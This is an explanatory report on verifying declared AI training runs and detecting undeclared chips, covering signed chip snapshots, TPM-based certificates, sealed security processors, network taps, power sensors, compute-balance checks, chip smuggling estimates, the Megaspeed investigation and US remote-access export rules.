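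If each chip uses its device key to sign the hash of its snapshot along with the time, the verifier can check that a particular chip held the right shard at the right point in the run. The signature is essential because large clusters usually train several copies of a model at once. Many chips hold the same shard and produce the same hash, so without signatures a snapshot from one chip could pass as evidence about all the others.

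A signed snapshot proves only that the weights were in the chip's memory, and a chip that was testing a checkpoint would hold them too. But if a chip took six snapshots at random times and all of them fit the transcript, it very probably worked on the run.

Counting each chip's operations would add another check. In the running example, the run needs 2 × 10^25 operations, so each of the 10,000 chips should have done about 2 × 10^21. If 5,000 undeclared chips had done an equal share of the work, the counters on the declared chips would add up to only 1.33 × 10^25, a third too few. The verifier could therefore detect undeclared chips without finding them, but only for a run it knew about. The developer could also make up the shortfall by running unrelated work on the declared chips, so the verifier would need the snapshots as well as the count.

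Ansari calls such counters the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal. Some versions would also stop the chip when it reached a set limit. One design spreads the security circuits across the chip, which provides backups but leaves each circuit physically exposed. Another puts them in a separate processor, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

### A signed fine-tuning run

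In a 2024 demonstration, AICert signed a record of a real, though much smaller, job. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a joint project of the security company Mithril and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. AICert uses a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a security component on most server motherboards that can store and sign hashes.

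As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of its firmware and main system files. AICert then adds hashes of the fine-tuning code, the data and the finished weights. The resulting signed certificate ties the weights to the software, the data and the amount of computing. Anyone with the data can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. This is much better than a developer's statement, because data or weights changed afterwards would no longer match the certificate.

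Aguirre and Millet don't mention the identity of individual GPUs. A motherboard's TPM can at best identify the server, so somebody could replace the GPUs without changing the TPM's key. The demonstration used a virtual TPM provided by Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the verifier has to trust Microsoft. Aguirre and Millet call the certificate "non-forgeable", but they acknowledge that nobody outside the project had audited AICert and that its robustness was untested. AICert worked only for fine-tuning with publicly available data.

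The running example would need certificates from 1,250 servers. Each certificate could show that its server ran the agreed code, but every training step combines results from many servers, and one server's TPM can't verify the results sent by the others. So the certificates would have to refer to one another for every step of the run.

They would also have to handle interruptions to training. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the running example would have about 280 interruptions. After each one, the developer might restart from a checkpoint on different servers, and the signed record would have to show the change.

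### Three ways to strengthen the link

Researchers are pursuing three main ways to link larger training runs to particular chips. One extends confidential computing to the whole cluster, another adds a security processor in a sealed enclosure, and the third monitors the chips from outside.

| Approach | Readiness in late 2026 | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-wide confidential computing | Products protect groups of 8 to 72 GPUs | Slower training, and possibly replacing older chips | The suspect holds the chips and may extract their keys |
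| Security processors in sealed enclosures | Designs, and early work on enclosures | New hardware for every chip or server | One broken processor undermines the evidence about its chips |
| Network taps and sensors | A tap design, and sensor tests on individual GPUs | Devices throughout the data centre, and a trusted cluster | Outside measurements are imprecise |

### Extending confidential computing

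Confidential computing is the closest to ordinary use. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, uses the combination of protected processor and GPU described earlier. To cover a training run, the encryption would have to extend between servers, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest. Each server could check the others' attestation reports before exchanging results with them.

Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could give verifiers the clearest view of what the chips compute, but they consider the security problems severe. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's built-in security technologies, and chip makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia produced in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

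Stealing one GPU's key does limited harm when a verifier is only counting chips, but more serious harm in a shared training run. The other chips use that GPU's results, so a false report from it can undermine claims about the whole calculation. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a customer loses all security guarantees if an attacker extracts even one such key.

### Security processors in sealed enclosures

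The second approach, a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG), puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate *guarantee processor*, which monitors the instructions and data going in and out. This avoids relying on the chip's own security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that one enclosure could also hold several chips. The running example would need 10,000 guarantee processors with one per chip, or 1,250 with one per server.

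The guarantee processors would sign their messages to one another, so together they could support a claim about the whole run, such as which chips exchanged results and how many operations they performed. This would solve the problem that AICert's separate certificates do not solve. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and enough speed to carry out its checks. If it also encrypts the chip's traffic, it must be fast enough to keep up with that traffic.

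The hardware is still at an early stage. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved engineering problem. The most relevant work from 2026 is TamperSec, a project to protect AI hardware against physical tampering. Cankaya and colleagues cite it as an example of such an enclosure. An enclosure alone provides no information about a training run, so the guarantee processor would still have to be built even if the enclosure worked.

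The processor could enforce rules as well as report, for instance by refusing to run a forbidden job. This is the most politically difficult feature because it would raise the same fear of a remote shutdown as region locking. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any such action. Enforcement is optional, though, since a processor that only reported could still provide all the evidence a verifier needs about chip use.

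### Network taps

One practical advantage of monitoring from outside is that verifiers could add some of the devices to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues describe *network taps* that would record random samples of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. Verifiers would compare these samples with the data the declared run should have produced. Chips in a large cluster constantly exchange the results of training steps, so a good match would be strong evidence that the connected chips took part in the run.

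Taps would be most informative close to the chips, but they are also hardest to install there. The connections are often proprietary or part of the chip's package, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to add taps. Taps farther away capture less of the traffic. The verifier also can't interpret encrypted traffic without the keys.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a tap for the edge of the data centre, where all traffic enters and leaves. It hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer stores the data and must produce any part of it on request. Optical splitters give both sides a copy of the signals, so each can check the other's equipment rather than having to trust a processor the other supplied. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

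They have not built a demonstration device, but they estimate that one would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Specialised equipment already processes traffic at that speed for other purposes, so closing the gap looks feasible.

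For the claim of use, this tap could show that the training data entered a building and the finished model left it. That would link the model to the site, but not to particular chips inside. Some information could also escape the checks. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could secretly send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

### Sensors on the power supply

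Sensors can provide evidence about an individual chip without reading any of its data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one H200. He recorded the current while the chip answered requests to a language model and while it was idle. He then trained a program on these recordings, without any examples of model training, to raise an alarm when the current looked different.

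The detector caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In two other 2026 studies that Kimpson summarises, programs that learned from labelled examples recognised training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. But detection fell as low as 43 per cent against some attempts to disguise the training.

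A sensor like this could expose a developer whose declared chips were really running a chatbot, but it is less helpful for telling one training run from another. Kimpson's program learns from examples what the declared work looks like. When he included training in those examples, the program could miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have to supervise the initial recordings closely.

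His tests used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt its methods to defeat the sensor. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single alarm while the chip was idle. If that rate held for all 10,000 chips in the running example, a verifier would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

Baker and colleagues would use sensors mainly to account for the total amount of work the chips do. If the declared job seems unnecessarily slow, or the chips draw more power than it should need, they may also be doing undeclared work. This method can't detect small amounts of such work, because power use gives only a rough estimate of the number of operations. The most precise version would need a sensor on every chip, or millions worldwide. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but wouldn't show which chip in the rack did the work.

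## Finding chips that were not declared

Serial numbers, signed reports and location checks only cover chips the verifier knows about. Even if all 10,000 declared chips in the running example pass every check, the developer could have used another 1,000 in a building it never mentioned. This is why completeness is the hardest of the five claims to verify. The verifier has to look for signs of other chips, and finding none may only mean that the search was poor.

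### Work that can happen elsewhere

Undeclared chips can influence a model even if they aren't used in its main training run. Developers usually train many small models first to choose the settings and the mixture of data. They could run these experiments on undeclared chips and bring the results to the declared site in a few pages of notes.

Synthetic data takes more computing but is almost as easy to move. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model would need 4 × 10^24 operations to write 5 trillion tokens. If the chips reached 20 per cent of their peak speed, the job would occupy about 3,900 H100s for 60 days. The text would take up about 20 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

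In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Chips not used for this adjustment can generate the attempts if they regularly receive an updated copy of the weights.

Distillation trains one model to imitate the answers of another, usually larger one. The developer might have trained the larger model on hidden chips, or a competitor might own that model and run it on its own chips. Ansari lists distillation among the ways to get around computing thresholds, along with fine-tuning and splitting a run across reporting boundaries.

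### The compute balance

The earlier training-compute formula can reveal undeclared chips if training a model took more operations than the declared site could have performed. In 60 days, the site could perform at most 5.1 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.03 × 10^26 in 8-bit.

| Parameters and tokens | Operations needed | Share of 16-bit maximum | Share of 8-bit maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
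| 200 billion, 17 trillion | 2.0 × 10^25 | 40% | 20% |
| 400 billion, 25 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | 117% | 58% |
| 400 billion, 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 234% | 117% |

The declared chips can't have trained the model in the bottom row in 60 days. The run would have needed 11,700 chips even at the 8-bit peak, and about 29,000 at a more realistic 40 per cent of the peak. The declared chips could have trained the model in the middle row only by using 8-bit arithmetic.

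The top row does not show whether undeclared chips were used. The declared chips could have done all the work at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, or 5,000 hidden chips could have helped while all 15,000 ran at 27 per cent. Without trustworthy operation counters on the declared chips, a verifier could not distinguish the second case from an ordinary, rather inefficient cluster.

These figures also assume that the verifier knows the number of parameters and tokens. Anyone can count the parameters in published weights, but the weights don't show how many tokens the model was trained on. If the verifier's estimates for the bottom row could be wrong by 20 per cent for parameters and 30 per cent for tokens, the run might have needed anything from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The lower figure is about two-thirds of the 8-bit maximum, so the verifier can no longer be sure that other chips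 took part. Mixture-of-experts models can cause a much larger error because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses an eighteenth.

A realistic limit on utilisation would make the test stricter. If the verifier could show that no cluster of this kind exceeds half its peak, the 8-bit maximum would fall to 5.1 × 10^25, and even the low estimate would exceed it, exposing the developer. But estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given job is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

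A similar calculation can reveal undeclared work on the declared chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre record all its jobs and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They concede that showing this is hard. The running example has 14.4 million chip-hours. If a tenth were unexplained, the chips, at 40 per cent utilisation, could have performed another 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the European threshold.

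### Production, sales and customs figures

Worldwide, a small percentage error in the registry calculation described earlier can amount to a large cluster's worth of chips. If a maker sold 4 million chips in a year and the registry accounted for 99 per cent of them, the missing 40,000 would be enough for four sites like the declared one.

A verifier who relies on sales records can also look for chips in the wrong country. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go directly to their final destinations without entering the country.

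Customs data can show where goods crossed a border. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That could be a sign of smuggling, but it would also happen if companies built data centres there and rented them to Chinese customers. The data also relies on declarations, which smugglers have falsified.

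Financial records can help find undeclared chips. HeadTopics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) describes a Reuters review of filings in a Chinese credit registry, which lists equipment that companies have used to secure loans. Reuters found up to 764 AI servers and modules in China, worth $270 million. The filings gave a location for much of the hardware, but they didn't establish how the servers had entered the country or whether they contained banned chips. An inspector would still have to open the servers to identify the chips.

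### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but it gives no upper limit.

The figure from court cases is much lower. The indictment in the Janford Realtor case alleges that two shipments to China included about 400 A100s, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Investigators stopped two more shipments. The Hao Global case involved at least $160 million worth of chips, including attempted exports, and prosecutors in the dummy-server case allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. Assuming that each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the three cases involve about 17,000 chips. If all $2.5 billion worth of servers in the dummy-server case went to China,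 the total would be about 67,000.

The large gap between these figures and 450,000 isn't surprising, because prosecutors only charge people they have caught. But the gap means the larger estimate depends mostly on indirect evidence.

Legal exports complicate the count further. The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data reported in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. But Nvidia said in August that its revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard. Many of the approved chips had apparently not been delivered by then, so subtracting approved exports from the chips found in China could badly underestimate smuggling.

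### Electricity, heat and satellite images

AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, the declared site would need about 15 megawatts. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

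A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts, and a new power connection of that size would be difficult to conceal. An extra 1,000 chips would need only 1.5 megawatts. At a declared site with 10,000 chips, they would raise consumption by a tenth, which the developer could blame on poor cooling. At any other site, their power use would look like that of a small factory.

Satellite photographs can show a new building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. According to Ansari, infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But neither kind of image shows whether the computers inside are training a language model or simulating the climate. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a less robust supplement to other evidence.

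Few error rates are available for these detection methods. Ansari says no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's test on a single chip is weak evidence about a whole building. It would be even harder to measure how often satellites miss hidden data centres, because researchers can only test the method on sites they already know about.

A better-tested method combines measurements of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that programs that use it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. These tests took place in data centres whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against people trying to evade detection. The method also requires access to the data centre, so it can detect undeclared training at a known site but cannot locate a hidden one.

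Even 95 per cent accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are undeclared training, and the program is equally accurate on both kinds. It would find nine or ten of the undeclared jobs but also wrongly flag about 500 others.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People who build or operate a hidden cluster could reveal it without any new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart, however, expect both whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective.

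A hypothetical calculation shows why they could reasonably disagree. If 50 people know about a hidden cluster and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 64 per cent. If the developer chooses more loyal staff and each person's chance falls to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10 per cent. Nobody has good figures for how likely each person is to report, and the chances would probably be lowest in a state that punishes the families of informers.

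Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages or recruit sources without the other side's consent. But Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find such evidence harder to verify. The White House's accusation against Moonshot had this weakness.

### Chips the developer never owned

A developer can also use chips that were never hidden without declaring them. If it rents them from a cloud company abroad, registries and location checks will show nothing wrong, and only the cloud company and its customer can say who used them.

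American rules long treated buying and renting chips differently. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified that exporting advanced chips to a company headquartered in China requires a licence even when the chips go to another country, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. The rules on renting were less clear. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* says overseas data centres could legally supply Chinese companies with computing power before November 2026. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited this since 2023, according to the National Law Review article.

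### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, it bought about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba. The purchase figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records. At $40,000 per chip, that would be about 115,000 chips, so this one case could greatly change any estimate of smuggling.

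The official record is much less detailed. The Commerce and Justice departments described the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* adds that Commerce had noticed signs of possible diversion, but the statement announced no charges.

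On 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but did not say that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. NextShark, citing Bloomberg, reports that Alibaba owns one of the listed companies. Alibaba called the listing an error and said that its unit had never diverted restricted chips.

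The site visit took place 17 months before the joint statement, but neither the statement, as reported, nor the listing gives the number of chips the inspectors found or identifies who was using them. Those would be the two most useful facts for a verifier. Chips missing from the data centre would suggest smuggling. If all the chips were there, the customer records would show whether Chinese developers had used them.

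### The new rule on remote access

BIS released a broader rule on 16 November 2026, the day before the joint statement. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

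The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would take more than a year to reach the European threshold, so the rule covers clusters much smaller than a frontier developer would need.

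The rule also treats it as a new transfer if a data centre starts using chips it already has for a Chinese customer above the limit. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how each data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before shipping. These records could be very useful to a verifier because they link the chips to their users.

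The limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centres", which share computing resources or workloads. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of 15 unconnected companies, none of which knew about the others. That would be awkward for training one model but work well for producing synthetic data. The rule also does not reveal rented chips when the customer is American or European.

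It is unclear whether BIS had the authority to make all of this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that the export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to change the law. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to chips, but was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. According to The Standard, Nvidia warned in July that it could have "a material impact on our business", but CBS News reports that the company now supports legislation that would explicitly authorize the rule.

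### Training spread over many sites

A developer that wanted to hide a large cluster could divide it among several buildings and train over the internet. The largest model in Ansari's examples of such training has 10 billion parameters. At the running example's ratio of 85 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size would take about 5 × 10^22 operations, a four-hundredth of what the 200-billion-parameter model needs. These examples are therefore far from proof that the method works at frontier scale.

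The main obstacle is the time it takes to combine the results. Suppose the declared run processes 16 million tokens per step, so each step takes about five seconds. If the developer divides the chips between two sites, the sites have to exchange about 400 gigabytes of weights. The exchange takes 32 seconds over a 100-gigabit link and 53 minutes over a 1-gigabit link.

Even on the 100-gigabit link, exchanging weights after every step would make the run more than seven times as long. The developer could instead let each site train its own copy of the model for 100 steps and then average the two copies. That would add only about 7 per cent to the training time on the 100-gigabit link, but the run would still take more than seven times as long on the 1-gigabit link. The copies also drift apart between exchanges, and the model may learn less from the same data.

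A few sites with fast private links therefore look much more practical than dozens of small ones on the public internet. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Twenty such sites could hold 100,000 H100s. Each would need only about 7.5 megawatts and would be much harder to find by satellite than one 150-megawatt campus.

Dividing the cluster hides the buildings, but the developer would still need to obtain 100,000 chips, servers, staff and fast links between sites, any of which could reveal the project. A state with its own chip factories might avoid detection, while a company would probably find it easier to rent chips. Undeclared training at frontier scale is therefore plausible for a determined state, but the 2026 results don't show that anyone has done it.

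Limits on network connections could make it harder to train a model across many groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart propose letting the chips in each group (of 128, for example) communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with the outside. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, the group would need only about half a megabyte a second to send its answers, and at that speed one exchange of weights would take nine days. The limit would not stop the chips from producing synthetic training data, because that is also sent out as text.
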